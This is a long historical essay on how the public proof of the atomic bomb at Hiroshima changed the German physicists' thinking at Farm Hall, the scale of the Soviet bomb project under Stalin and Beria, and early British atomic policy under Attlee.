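Late that night Heisenberg admitted to Hahn that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, because he had never believed anyone could obtain it pure. He then made a rough estimate of about a ton, though Hahn had reminded him earlier in the evening that he used to say 50 kilograms. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that Heisenberg's reasoning was wrong and that he also made an arithmetic error, since the reasoning should have given 13 tons.

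On 14 August, Heisenberg gave the other internees a lecture that outlined a proper calculation. Bernstein and Cassidy see no convincing evidence that he had done one during the war. If they are right, he took eight days to outline a calculation he had neglected for about six years because, by his own account, he thought the material was out of reach. This is good evidence that proof changes what a scientist bothers to work on. But he also had a week of newspaper reports and few other duties, and the calculation was a small part of what a bomb required. Bernstein and Cassidy conclude that the Germans had not tackled any of the really hard problems.

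The physicists disagreed about how much the news would help the Soviet Union. Heisenberg thought that good Soviet physicists such as Lev Landau could build a bomb, since there was "not much to it if you know the fission" and the whole difficulty was separating isotopes. Hahn thought the British and Americans were far better at that. Wirtz and Weizsäcker agreed that the Russians would need at least ten years, but they took four.

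### What historians dispute

British agents transcribed and translated only the conversations they thought had intelligence value, and Rittner then summarised and excerpted the English text. The British government kept the resulting reports secret until 1992. When it released them, *The New York Review of Books* noted that earlier German explanations were given long after the events and could have been self-serving. A later German publication, *Operation Epsilon*, adds letters, diary entries and short reports that the internees wrote at the time.

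The main dispute is whether the Germans had failed to build a bomb or refused to. On the evening of 6 August, Weizsäcker said that the physicists had not wanted to build one "on principle." Hahn answered that he did not believe this. Max von Laue, an internee who had done no fission research, wrote in 1959 that the group had developed this version of events in table conversations after Hiroshima. According to him, Weizsäcker led these discussions, Heisenberg was mostly silent, and nobody mentioned an ethical point of view. Robert Jungk's *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns* and Thomas Powers's *Heisenberg's War* give versions of the refusal story, which Bernstein and Cassidy reject.

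In Klaus Gottstein's kinder account, Heisenberg had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was feasible in principle but would take many years and was beyond Germany's wartime means, and probably its enemies' too. On this reading, Hiroshima showed Heisenberg that he had misjudged the cost and time needed more than the physics.

The dispute matters here because the lecture of 14 August is evidence for Wiener's claim only if Heisenberg had not secretly known the answer before. His private talk with Hahn makes it unlikely that he had. Hahn asked him directly, and Heisenberg, who did not know about the microphones, gave a badly wrong answer.

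The internees' memories of their earlier beliefs are less reliable. On 6 August, Heisenberg said that about a year before, a contact in the Foreign Office had asked him whether an American uranium bomb was possible, and he had answered no "with complete conviction." The next day he said that in July 1944 he had told a senior SS official that it was absolutely possible. He may have told the two men different things. But people also tend to remember having expected what later happened, so his disbelief at dinner is better evidence of what he had thought before.

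### Kurchatov's clues

Soviet physicists had an earlier, more specific hint, which concerned reactors. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a light material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen and is hard to produce.

At a conference in 1940, Igor Kurchatov, who later led the scientific side of the Soviet bomb project, reviewed the prospects for a chain reaction. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) reports that he described two ways forward. The first used natural uranium with heavy water, and the second used uranium enriched in uranium-235 with ordinary water, or possibly with another light substance such as carbon, if it absorbed few enough neutrons. He did not list natural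 uranium with graphite, which Fermi used to achieve a chain reaction in Chicago in 1942.

The German invasion interrupted this research. In the autumn of 1942 Kurchatov began reading reports from Soviet spies, and on 22 March 1943 he wrote about them to Mikhail Pervukhin, an official who supervised the uranium work. He had noticed "fragmentary remarks" suggesting that a reactor could make use of uranium-238, and that its product might replace uranium-235 in a bomb. He had then gone back to American papers in the journal *Physical Review* and studied them closely. The papers were public, but the remarks gave him a reason to search them for a route to the bomb.

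That year Kurchatov's new laboratory planned a reactor using natural uranium and graphite, and he worked on it himself. He also recruited the physicist Isai Gurevich. According to МИФИ's *Гуревич Исай Израилевич* (2007), Gurevich and Isaak Pomeranchuk obtained a theoretical result within the year.

Soviet work on natural uranium is an imperfect example of Wiener's principle. In a perfect one, Soviet physicists would have ruled out natural uranium, learned in 1943 that others were using it, and quickly found the arrangement of fuel and moderator they had missed. But Kurchatov's 1940 review had treated natural uranium with heavy water as workable, and the reports he was reading by 1943 contained much more than whether a method worked. In September 1944 he told Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, that he had spent a month on new material running to 3,000 pages. The change of mind about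 graphite may have come from a hint, from details in the reports, or from the laboratory's own work.

Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that intelligence shortened the Soviet project by about a year and prevented some mistakes. They work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, so they have some reason to credit the physicists over the spies. Still, if thousands of pages of technical information saved about one year out of six, just knowing that a bomb was possible could hardly have taken Soviet scientists halfway to building one.

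The hints didn't stop the laboratory from pursuing dead ends either. Its 1943 plan also included a reactor using natural uranium and ordinary water, which could not work because ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons.

A rival's success can even lead a follower away from a better method. Kurchatov was surprised that Western physicists preferred diffusion to centrifuges, machines that separate isotopes by spinning them. Yet his laboratory planned in 1943 to choose between diffusion and electromagnetic separation. Ord recounts that the American, British and Soviet teams all abandoned centrifuges after practical difficulties. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges working with relatively minor innovations, and the machines became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. The Soviet team had technical reasons to drop centrifuges, but the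 Western preference for diffusion can only have made that decision easier.

### The German mistake about graphite

Heisenberg considered both graphite and heavy water in the autumn of 1939, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. In January 1941, Walther Bothe, an exceptional experimentalist in Heidelberg, measured how readily graphite absorbed neutrons. His figure was more than twice Fermi's, probably because his graphite was impure. He concluded that graphite would not work with natural uranium, which left the Germans with heavy water.

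Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, working at Cambridge, made a similar mistake. But Britain, unlike Germany, had allies in America with a better measurement. Fermi's colleague Leo Szilard had been pressing him since 1939 to keep his results secret.

Heavy water was an expensive choice. At Farm Hall, Harteck recalled that there were three ways to make it, and that the most expensive cost four times as much as the cheapest. He said officials had kept arguing because nobody would spend ten million marks if three million might do. In the declassified CIA article *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, Lowenhaupt writes that the Germans finished the war just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, still using heavy water.

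A rumour that the Americans had a working reactor might not have exposed Bothe's mistake. The Germans already believed that a heavy-water reactor would work, so they could have explained the rumour without doubting his measurement of graphite. To find the error, they would have needed to hear that the American reactor used graphite.

The news of Hiroshima did not give them that information, and it even misled Weizsäcker about reactors. On 7 August he read in a newspaper that the Allies were unable to control atomic energy. He concluded that they had no reactor yet and that the German work would still be of considerable value to the Allies, but the Americans had had a reactor since 1942.

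## The Soviet Union before and after Hiroshima

The MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941, about three months after the British committee finished it. Almost four years before Hiroshima, Soviet leaders therefore had a serious scientific judgement that a bomb could be built, and by 1945 their spies had supplied thousands of pages of further material. Yet their own project employed about a thousand people at most in early 1945, and grew to more than 600,000 by 1951. Historians disagree about what the bombing added to what Soviet leaders already knew.

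### What Moscow had learned by 1945

David Holloway, a Stanford historian, wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), one of the first full histories of the Soviet project. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he stresses how much Soviet physicists had worked out for themselves. By 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated a critical mass of 10 kilograms. They started from a published paper by Rudolf Peierls that the Frisch–Peierls memorandum also drew on. Their figure was much nearer the modern value than the memorandum's 600 grams. Germany invaded in June 1941, before the two physicists could publish, and nearly all the research stopped.

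According to Holloway's book, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, the MAUD report almost certainly came from John Cairncross, one of the five Cambridge graduates who spied for the Soviet Union. Cairncross also passed on a British government panel's comments on the report. Holloway gives two reasons why nobody in Moscow acted on either document. German armies were driving toward Moscow, and a bomb that might be ready in three years was no help against them. Beria, Stalin's security chief, also suspected a trap because the information from the Cambridge spies seemed too good. Either reason would have been enough to cause the delay, so the delay does not show how likely Soviet leaders thought a bomb was.

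News of German work on uranium then reached Stalin by a different route and made him think seriously about resuming research. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, trace the first real change in the Kremlin's view to secret reports revealing that Britain and the United States were both starting massive efforts to build a fission weapon. Until then, officials had assumed that nobody could develop one in the foreseeable future.

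Stalin may not have mattered most at this stage. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a journal review of Holloway's book, objects that he credits Stalin with every important decision. According to the reviewer, Beria directed the atomic espionage from the beginning of the war and first drew Stalin's attention to the British and American plans in early 1942. If so, Beria collected and passed on material that he did not fully trust.

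Kurchatov, the Soviet project's future scientific leader, had fewer doubts. The intelligence files he began reading in the autumn of 1942 included a Russian translation of the British MAUD report. In Holloway's paraphrase, Kurchatov concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought, and that very good physicists had written the report. So he was largely convinced almost three years before Hiroshima. More intelligence followed, some of it from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos.

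### A laboratory with two lathes

The Soviet project officially began on 28 September 1942 with the Soviet State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942). The archive's English title misnames the committee, which was the small wartime cabinet that Stalin led, known by its Russian initials GKO. The GKO ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research on uranium and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. It also ordered a special laboratory, an apparatus for separating isotopes by heat, and an experimental centrifuge, which a factory in Kazan was to build. The Academy was to separate only enough uranium-235 for research.

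The Soviet Union's wartime atomic project was a small effort to find out whether a bomb could be built. Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, explains that Moscow could not afford to spend massively on an uncertain gain while it was fighting Germany. The battle of Stalingrad was under way, and Holloway notes that recruiting scientists during the war was very slow.

Stalin gave the project to Vyacheslav Molotov, his foreign minister, who had to find a scientist to lead it. Kovalchuk and colleagues quote Molotov's later recollection that he first approached Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist who had spent years at Cambridge. Kapitsa told him that the atomic bomb was a matter for the future, not a weapon for this war. Molotov then chose Kurchatov, who was younger and little known.

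On 27 November 1942 Kurchatov proposed that the GKO set up a special committee on uranium, with Molotov as chairman and scientists among its members. Stalin created a similar committee almost 33 months later. Both the idea of the committee and the scientific argument for it predated Hiroshima.

Kurchatov's Laboratory No. 2 opened in April 1943. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, he had a gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, six tons of steel, two lathes, 30,000 rubles, ten apartments and 500 square metres of space. Ord counts about 20 scientists on the project that year, with about 30 support staff. A January 1944 staff list shows about 100 people at the laboratory, including support staff. In April the government gave the laboratory 4 million rubles for the year.

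Uranium was the worst shortage. In July 1943 Kurchatov told Molotov that the country needed to accumulate 100 tons of it in 1944–45. In April 1944 the government ordered 500 kilograms of uranium metal for that year, about one percent of the nearly 50 tons later used in the first Soviet reactor, which was experimental.

The project's managers also complained about its organisation. Military Review's *Unread pages*, a popular article and a weaker source than the decrees, reports that the official Mikhail Pervukhin wrote to Stalin in May 1944 to propose a Uranium Council.

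Kurchatov's own complaint is better documented. In a letter to Beria dated 29 September 1944 (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*), he wrote that scientists and engineers abroad were working on uranium on a scale without precedent in the history of science. He called the Soviet position "completely unsatisfactory", despite the progress of the past two years. In the full text, which Kovalchuk and colleagues reproduce, he wrote that raw materials and isotope separation were in the worst state, that Laboratory No. 2 lacked equipment, and that other organisations made little progress because they had no common leadership and underestimated the problem. He appealed to national standing, asking for an effort worthy of "our Great State in world culture", and did not mention any danger from an American or German bomb.

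The GKO responded on 3 December 1944 by giving the laboratory land for new buildings in Moscow and making Beria responsible for the uranium work. Holloway agrees that the project moved faster after that.

The Soviet atomic project remained small, however. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin to expand it over the following year, and they wanted 400 more people at Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. Holloway describes the programme they proposed as still essentially laboratory work. He estimates that about a thousand people, perhaps fewer, worked on the whole Soviet project in early 1945, roughly as many as had worked on the German one.

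That same month a Soviet mission searched eastern Germany for nuclear scientists and materials. Most of the important scientists had already left for the West, but Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found 100 tons of uranium oxide in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov had been working with about seven tons and had expected to wait until at least 1948 for Soviet mines to produce the 100 tons he needed. According to Khariton, Kurchatov thought the find saved a year in building the first reactor. Even so, in August 1945 the government did not know where it would get uranium for a full programme.

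### The decree of 20 August 1945

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree creating a Special Committee on the atomic bomb. Most of the decree's 13 points concern who could give orders to whom (Soviet State Defense Committee, 1945).

The Special Committee had nine members, with Beria as chairman. Kurchatov and Kapitsa were the only physicists. The others included Georgy Malenkov, one of Stalin's closest political associates; Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Gosplan, the state planning agency; and Boris Vannikov, the commissar for munitions. Together, the members could command almost anything the Soviet economy produced. Most of the scientists sat on a separate Technical Council, which examined research plans and designs before the committee saw them.

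Stalin gave the committee authority over all uranium work, from research and geological surveys to factories and "the development and production of an atomic bomb". Under the committee, a new First Main Directorate was to run the laboratories and plants. Vannikov became its director and gave up the munitions ministry. The committee had ten days to recommend which existing institutes and factories the government should transfer to the directorate.

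The financial rules put few limits on the project. The committee had its own budget and account at the State Bank. It decided how much money, labour and material the directorate needed, and Gosplan was to enter those amounts in the national budget as "Special Expenditures of the GKO". The decree set no limit in rubles. It also excused the directorate and its enterprises from registering their staff with the financial authorities, which removed a routine check on how many people they employed.

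In a planned economy, money alone was not enough to get steel or machinery, so Voznesensky had to create a directorate inside Gosplan to supply the committee. The directorate's head, Nikolai Borisov, gave up his other planning duties. No organisation or person could interfere in the project, or ask for information about it, without special permission from the GKO.

In his decree, Stalin told the committee to use uranium deposits at home and in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries. The decree did not name Germany, where Soviet geologists found the largest deposits in 1946. In the project's early years, most of the uranium came from Eastern Europe.

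The last point put Beria in charge of all atomic intelligence, including the work of military spies. Stalin wanted "more complete technical and economic information about the uranium industry and about atomic bombs." In one operation, Soviet agents went to Copenhagen hoping to learn American secrets from Niels Bohr. The physicist Yakov Terletsky described the episode in a memoir.

In 1942 the GKO wanted to know whether a bomb was possible. In August 1945 it assumed that one could be built, and its decree dealt with ore, factories, staff and secrecy. Its order of December 1944 had been an intermediate step, since most of it concerned the laboratory.

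### "On a Russian scale"

Stalin met Kurchatov for about an hour on the evening of 25 January 1946, with Molotov and Beria present. According to *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (Kurchatov, 1946), Stalin said that small-scale work was not worth the time and that Kurchatov should work broadly, "on a Russian scale". He promised the utmost help and told Kurchatov not to look for the cheapest methods.

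Stalin also talked about rewards. The country had suffered a great deal, he said, but it could still let several thousand people live well and several thousand more live better than very well, with cars and country houses. He wanted to make full use of German scientists, equipment and factories. But the conversation also turned to doubts about whether Kapitsa, Abram Ioffe and other leading physicists were working for the good of the Motherland. Soviet leaders still did not trust their scientists after Hiroshima, but that trust was less necessary because nobody now had to take a physicist's word that a bomb could work.

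Two English versions of the notes give opposite meanings to one of Stalin's instructions. In the translation published by the Wilson Center, an American research institute, Stalin said it was not necessary to work "quickly and in vulgar fundamental forms". In Radchenko's version, he told Kurchatov to work quickly, in a crude and basic way, and compared the bomb to the first steam locomotive. Radchenko's version fits the rest of the meeting better, since the participants also wanted a list of everything that would speed up the work. Radchenko interprets the instruction to mean that Kurchatov should rely on what the spies had collected, but the published excerpts from the notes do not mention spies.

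Kovalchuk and colleagues describe how Kurchatov's team built and dismantled four trial assemblies of graphite and uranium, each larger than the last, before building the first Soviet reactor. This fifth assembly, F-1, contained 450 tons of graphite. It achieved a chain reaction at six in the evening on 25 December 1946, and Beria came to see it the next day.

In the spring of 1945, before Hiroshima, Laboratory No. 2 started developing a much larger reactor to make plutonium. Kurchatov chose the design that summer. The reactor, in the Urals, reached its intended power in June 1948. A chemical plant to extract the plutonium opened that December, and a plant to turn it into metal followed in February 1949. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949 in the steppe west of Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, a little over four years after the American test of July 1945.

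The Special Committee members who attended the test reported to Stalin the next day that "four years of intense work" had fulfilled his order. They evidently counted from August 1945, although Kurchatov had been running a laboratory since 1943 and Beria had been in charge since December 1944. They had good reason to flatter Stalin by dating the project from his own decree, but the project also grew after that date.

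### The size of the change

Few of the available figures measure the same thing before and after August 1945.

| | Before August 1945 | After August 1945 | Source and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 100 at Laboratory No. 2 in January 1944; about 1,000 or fewer in the whole project in early 1945 | More than 600,000 in 1951 | The laboratory figure comes from a staff list cited by Kovalchuk and colleagues and is good. The 1,000 is Holloway's estimate. He takes the 1951 total from official figures. |
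| Money | 30,000 rubles to start in 1943; 4 million rubles for the laboratory in 1944 | No ceiling in the decree of 20 August | Government orders support the early figures, but these omit spending by other institutes and factories. The decree shows the spending rules and gives no total. |
| Construction | A 20-hectare site in Moscow and a few unfinished or converted buildings | More than 200,000 people in 1951 | The early description is good. The later figure is rounded and includes everyone involved in construction. |
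| Uranium mining and prospecting | Little organised mining, and no secure supply | About 300,000 people in 1951, some 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe | Holloway's breakdown of the official total, in round numbers. |
| Prison labour | No reliable figure | Thousands of prisoners on construction and mining sites | Radchenko gives only this order of magnitude. The prisoners may already be in the totals above, so nobody should add them again. |

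The number of people in the Soviet project rose at least 600-fold between early 1945 and 1951, if Holloway's estimate is right. That comparison exaggerates the immediate effect of Hiroshima, because by 1951, two years after its first test, the Soviet Union was producing bombs and working on a hydrogen bomb. The 1951 count also includes miners. The Soviet Union had to find and mine most of its own uranium, whereas the American project got much of its uranium from existing stocks of Belgian Congo ore.

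Excluding miners and prospectors, the Soviet total was about 300,000 people, more than twice the American peak of 125,000. The burden was even heavier because the Soviet Union was much poorer. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the European part of the country. More than 200,000 people who could have been rebuilding homes, railways and ordinary factories were working on the bomb instead.

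In February 1946 Stalin argued in a speech at the Bolshoi Theatre that wars were inevitable as long as imperialism existed. Holloway, in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, connects the speech with a policy of investing in heavy industry and in science and technology, including rockets, radar and jet engines as well as the bomb. The speech disappointed Soviet citizens who had hoped for an easier life after the war. They would probably have been disappointed even without the atomic project, which competed for resources alongside other weapons, though it took some of the country's best engineers and scarcest materials. No available figure shows how many houses or tractors the Soviet Union went without because of the project.

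Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, emphasises that central planning made it possible to shift resources to the bomb. Shamberg, an economist who spent most of his career in the Soviet Union, describes hundreds of research institutes, design offices and factories that the leadership drew into the project. Once Stalin made the bomb his top priority, nobody outside the leadership could refuse to pay for it. A democratic government with the same information and fear would have found it harder to commit these resources.

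### Did Hiroshima convince the leadership?

Kurchatov believed in the bomb long before Stalin funded it on a large scale. One explanation is that Stalin and the people around him did not really believe the scientists and spies until the Americans used a bomb. A 1995 article by Carnegie Corporation of New York about Holloway's book gives a version of this explanation, in which the leadership missed the bomb's importance despite what Fuchs had passed on, and large-scale funding followed Hiroshima.

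Beria's suspicion in 1941 supports this explanation, as does Kurchatov's complaint in 1944 that other organisations underestimated the problem. Scientific advice was also mixed. Kapitsa had told Molotov that the bomb belonged to the future, and other senior scientists had expressed doubts when the government consulted them during the war. The leadership had some reason to wait when one physicist was optimistic and several others were doubtful.

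Two days after Hiroshima, Stalin discussed the bomb with the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, according to the record in Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?* (2022). Stalin said his scientists had called the bomb a very difficult problem and had failed to solve it. He thought the Germans had got no results and England had got nowhere despite its excellent physicists. When Stalin said the American project must have been very expensive, Harriman told him it had cost over two billion dollars.

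These remarks are weak evidence of what Stalin had believed earlier, because he was talking to the representative of a country he was spying on. Taken at face value, they suggest that he had seen several countries fail and had doubted that success was near. But his intelligence service had obtained the MAUD report, so somebody in Moscow knew that the British had made progress. Either Stalin had not absorbed the reports or he was hiding what he knew. The remarks are better evidence that he was interested in the cost, which the spies' reports could not have established before the Americans finished.

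The request of May 1945 is harder to explain this way. If disbelief at the top had been the only obstacle, we would expect Kurchatov and Beria to have asked for a great deal and Stalin to have refused, but they asked for 400 people. They may have asked only for what they thought Stalin would approve. They were also short of uranium, and hiring tens of thousands of workers would have been pointless without ore or a tested reactor design.

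In the earlier model, Kurchatov's estimate of the chance of success was already high, so the news could not have raised it much. Stalin's may have been much lower. Hiroshima probably raised Stalin's estimate to about the same level as Kurchatov's, which would explain why the same scientists, with much the same information, suddenly got almost everything they wanted. But nobody wrote down in August 1945 that Stalin had changed his mind about whether a bomb would work.

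### Fear, prestige and the lost balance

Holloway also gives a different reason for the crash programme. He says in his American Experience interview that Stalin saw Hiroshima as aimed at the Soviet Union. Japan was close to defeat, and Soviet troops were about to attack it. Stalin thought the Americans wanted to deny him gains in the Far East and frighten him into concessions in Europe. Shamberg likewise writes that without atomic weapons Stalin felt exposed to blackmail and even nuclear attack. On this account, the bombing made a Soviet bomb more valuable, whether or not Stalin already believed one could be built.

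Stalin did not sound alarmed when he spoke to Harriman, the American ambassador, on 8 August. He said the bomb might give the Japanese a pretext to form a government that would surrender. When Harriman spoke of peaceful uses, Stalin agreed, and said the secret would have to be well kept. His calm proves little, though, because a frightened leader would hardly have admitted it to an American ambassador.

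Later statements from Moscow belittled the bomb. *The Soviet Union and the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (Romei, 2020) examines a nine-page report by Soviet embassy staff who visited both cities in September 1945. The staff, none of whom were scientists, mocked Japanese newspapers for exaggerating the after-effects and described grass turning green and new leaves on scorched trees. In the margins of the surviving copy, someone marked passages about ruined buildings and possible protective clothing, but none about injuries to people.

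Romei thinks the embassy staff wrote what Stalin wanted to hear, at a time when he was playing down the American bomb and pushing his own project. Molotov sent the report to Stalin, Beria and other leaders on 22 November 1945. By then the Special Committee had existed for three months, so the report cannot have prompted the decree. It also cannot show that Stalin was unafraid in August.

Radchenko gives more weight to Stalin's contempt for the bomb. In November 1945 Stalin told the Polish communist leader Władysław Gomułka that armies, not atomic bombs, decided wars. Radchenko links this remark to the embassy's reports, although Stalin may have made it before Molotov circulated the one surviving report. He argues that Stalin wanted the bomb mainly as a sign of great-power status and thought little of its military use. He also points out that Molotov refused to give way to the Americans at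 a conference in London that autumn, even when US Secretary of State James Byrnes threatened to pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket.

Holloway would expect the same defiance from a leader who did feel threatened. He argues that Stalin thought any concession would invite further demands, and that Stalin therefore became more difficult in order to show that nobody could intimidate him. So we cannot judge from Soviet diplomacy how frightened Stalin was. His spending is better evidence that he wanted a bomb very badly, but he could have wanted it for prestige as well as for protection. Prestige was already an argument in 1944, before anyone had a bomb to threaten with, when Kurchatov appealed to the standing of a great state.

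The most quoted evidence for the threat is Stalin's supposed remark, just after the bombing, that "the balance has been destroyed." According to a blog post of February 2007, he said this on 7 August to Beria and a group of scientists at his country house at Kuntsevo, and added that it could not be allowed. In the same passage, he describes atomic blackmail as American policy. The post appears to reproduce part of a longer English narrative, but cites no book, witness or archive.

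The remark does not appear in the decree of 20 August, the record of the talk with Harriman or the published excerpts from Kurchatov's notes of January 1946. Stalin may have said something like it, since it fits the view that Holloway attributes to him. But no witness has been identified, so it is not good evidence for his exact words or for a meeting on 7 August. Even if genuine, the remark concerns American power and does not show that Stalin had doubted that a bomb could be built.

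### Had the change come in December 1944?

Lev Ryabev, the last head of the Soviet ministry that ran the nuclear industry, is quoted by Kovalchuk and colleagues as dating the turning point to the beginning of December 1944, when Beria took control. That was eight months before Hiroshima. If he is right, the public proof that a bomb could be built played no part in the main decision.

There is a good case that the Soviet Union was already working toward an actual bomb before Hiroshima. Kurchatov complained in September 1944 about poor supplies and divided leadership, and two months later Beria, the most feared administrator in the country, took over the project. Radchenko sees the transfer as a sign that Stalin was determined not to let the United States get too far ahead. Beria could draw on the resources of the security police, which also ran the Gulag, the system of forced-labour camps.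 In the following months, Laboratory No. 2 began designing a reactor to produce plutonium, and the government sent a mission to Germany for uranium.

But the May 1945 request is evidence against Ryabev's dating. Beria's appointment had given the project a more powerful manager, but almost six months later it was still small and not yet an industry, and its managers wanted to make it only moderately larger. Ryabev may have dated the programme's birth from a change of management because he was an administrator himself, who ran the ministry that grew out of it. Kovalchuk and colleagues quote him but use the phrase "turning point" for the events of 1945.

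The Soviet bomb programme would probably have expanded somewhat after August 1945 even if the American bomb had remained secret, because the end of the war let the government begin to move factories, engineers and officials from conventional weapons to the bomb. Vannikov, who had spent the war supplying ammunition, became available. Yet Germany had already surrendered, or was about to, when Beria and Kurchatov asked for their 400 people. If peace alone had been enough to start a crash programme, they should have been planning a much larger one by then.

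Another possible trigger for the Soviet decision to build a bomb was the Allied conference at Potsdam, where Truman mentioned to Stalin on 24 July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Truman spoke cryptically and believed that Stalin had not understood him. Radchenko thinks Stalin did understand, since he had known about the American research for years. Some Russian accounts place the decision almost immediately after this conversation, which would mean that a private hint and the spies' reports were enough to prompt it.

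The decree came four weeks after Potsdam and two weeks after Hiroshima, so either event could have prompted it. It also came two days after Truman refused to let Soviet troops occupy part of the Japanese island of Hokkaido. That refusal may have hardened Stalin's attitude, but officials probably needed more than two days to prepare such a detailed reorganisation.

The change in scale after August 1945 is much better documented than the reason for it. Kurchatov already believed before Hiroshima that a bomb could be built, and Beria had begun to organise the work. Without the bombing, they would probably have kept expanding the project and used the German uranium to build their first reactor. It is much less likely that Stalin would have given them an unlimited budget within two weeks, while the country was in ruins.

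It remains uncertain how far Stalin launched the crash programme out of new confidence that a bomb could be built, and how far out of fear or a desire for prestige. In January 1946 he advised against seeking the cheapest methods, which suggests he no longer expected the money to be wasted, though a frightened ruler might have given the same advice. In either case, secret evidence had limited influence on him. The physicists' confidence and thousands of pages from the spies had secured a laboratory and the promise of a reactor, but the crash programme began only after the Americans had publicly used the bomb.

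## Britain, whose scientists already knew

On 1 July 1945, five weeks before Hiroshima, Winston Churchill initialled a minute agreeing that the United States could use the atomic bomb on Japan. The United States needed British approval because the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, which merged the two countries' projects, barred either from using the bomb without the other's consent. British scientists had judged a bomb practicable in 1941 and had since worked on it at Los Alamos, so they knew before Hiroshima that it could be built.

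Very few British politicians knew as much. *The Nuclear Certificate*, Peter Hennessy's introduction to a collection of Cabinet papers on the bomb, recounts that in March 1944 Churchill refused to let even the ministers for the army, navy and air force hear about the project. Early in 1945 the King's private secretary knew far more about the bomb than anyone in the War Cabinet except Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) argues that Churchill himself only dimly understood how revolutionary the weapon was, and that he consented to the bombings because he badly wanted close ties with America.

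Clement Attlee, the Labour leader, who had sat in the War Cabinet, became prime minister on 26 July. He later recalled that when the wartime coalition broke up he had not known the bomb was nearly ready. His biographer Kenneth Harris suggested that Truman told him on 1 August. Attlee's colleagues in the new government had "not the remotest idea" about the bomb, according to *Use of New Bomb*, a New Zealand newspaper report from the week of the bombing. In the earlier model's terms, most of the ministers who would have to provide the money had no estimate of success, though the scientists' estimate was already close to 1.

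### Plans that came before the proof

Britain was preparing for its own bomb well before August 1945. The Quebec Agreement let the United States limit Britain's commercial use of atomic energy after the war. British officials accepted this in exchange for the technical information they would need for a post-war weapons project. In November 1944 six scientists, including James Chadwick and John Cockcroft, met in Washington and proposed an atomic research establishment in Britain, costing about £1.5 million. The committee in charge of the British project endorsed the idea in April 1945.

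In June 1945 Sir Henry Tizard, a scientist who had been important in the development of radar, gave ministers and officials a report on the future of war. His committee had held 30 formal meetings and heard 100 witnesses. It concluded that a single bomber with an atomic bomb could do as much damage as 1,000 bombers with ordinary bombs, according to The National Archives' *‘Only a bold course can save civilisation’*.

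Before 1945 Britain's main obstacle was money, not doubt that a bomb could be built. During the war the British considered building one without American help and found that the cost would be enormous, the work would disrupt the rest of the war effort, and the bomb would probably come too late to affect the war in Europe. The last two objections no longer applied once the war ended, but the country was poorer by then.

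### GEN 75 and Attlee's memorandum

Attlee convened a small committee of ministers on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Its official name was GEN 75, but he called it his "Atomic Bomb Committee". The first members included Ernest Bevin, foreign secretary, and Stafford Cripps, president of the Board of Trade. Hugh Dalton, chancellor of the exchequer, joined soon afterward. The committee did not report to the full Cabinet, and some Cabinet ministers may not have known it existed.

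A separate Advisory Committee on Atomic Energy, under Anderson, supplied the expertise. Churchill, now leader of the opposition, asked Attlee in the Commons on 21 August to confirm that it would deal only with technical matters, and Attlee answered that the government would decide policy and the committee would advise (Hansard, 1945).

A week later Attlee gave GEN 75 a memorandum he had written himself. According to *Clement Attlee and the bomb* (Oxford University Press, 2015), he thought the kind of war his generation knew was "completely out of date" and that another major war would destroy great cities and kill millions. Some form of deterrence seemed to be the only answer, but he worried about what would happen if it failed. His first choice was international control of the bomb. Attlee no longer doubted that the bomb worked, but he did not know who would control it. In a line quoted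 in the online discussion *Wasn't Attlee wrong?*, he wrote, "We cannot plan our future while this major factor is uncertain."

Attlee attributed much of his change of outlook to Hiroshima. In September he wrote to Truman that since the Americans had demonstrated "the terrible effectiveness of the atomic bomb" he had become increasingly aware that the world faced entirely new conditions. The letter is some of the best British evidence that a demonstration could change a leader's outlook when secret reports had not. But Attlee had barely seen the secret reports, and a good briefing in 1944 might have had the same effect.

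### A laboratory and a reactor

The first spending followed the plans of 1944. On 29 October 1945 Attlee told Parliament that the government would build a research establishment, at a cost of about £1 million plus £500,000 a year to run it. A committee later chose an airfield at Harwell, near Oxford. Roitto (2015), in *Dissenting Visions*, a study of British atomic policy in 1945–46, describes how the government arranged for a friendly member of Parliament to ask about the plan, so that the announcement would look like an answer to public concern. Roitto thinks the announcement may also have been a veiled threat to the Americans, who were reluctant to discuss further cooperation.

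That autumn the British ambassador, Lord Halifax, told the joint committee in Washington that the establishment would include a reactor for research. Britain had not yet decided whether to build large plants to make fissile material, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*.

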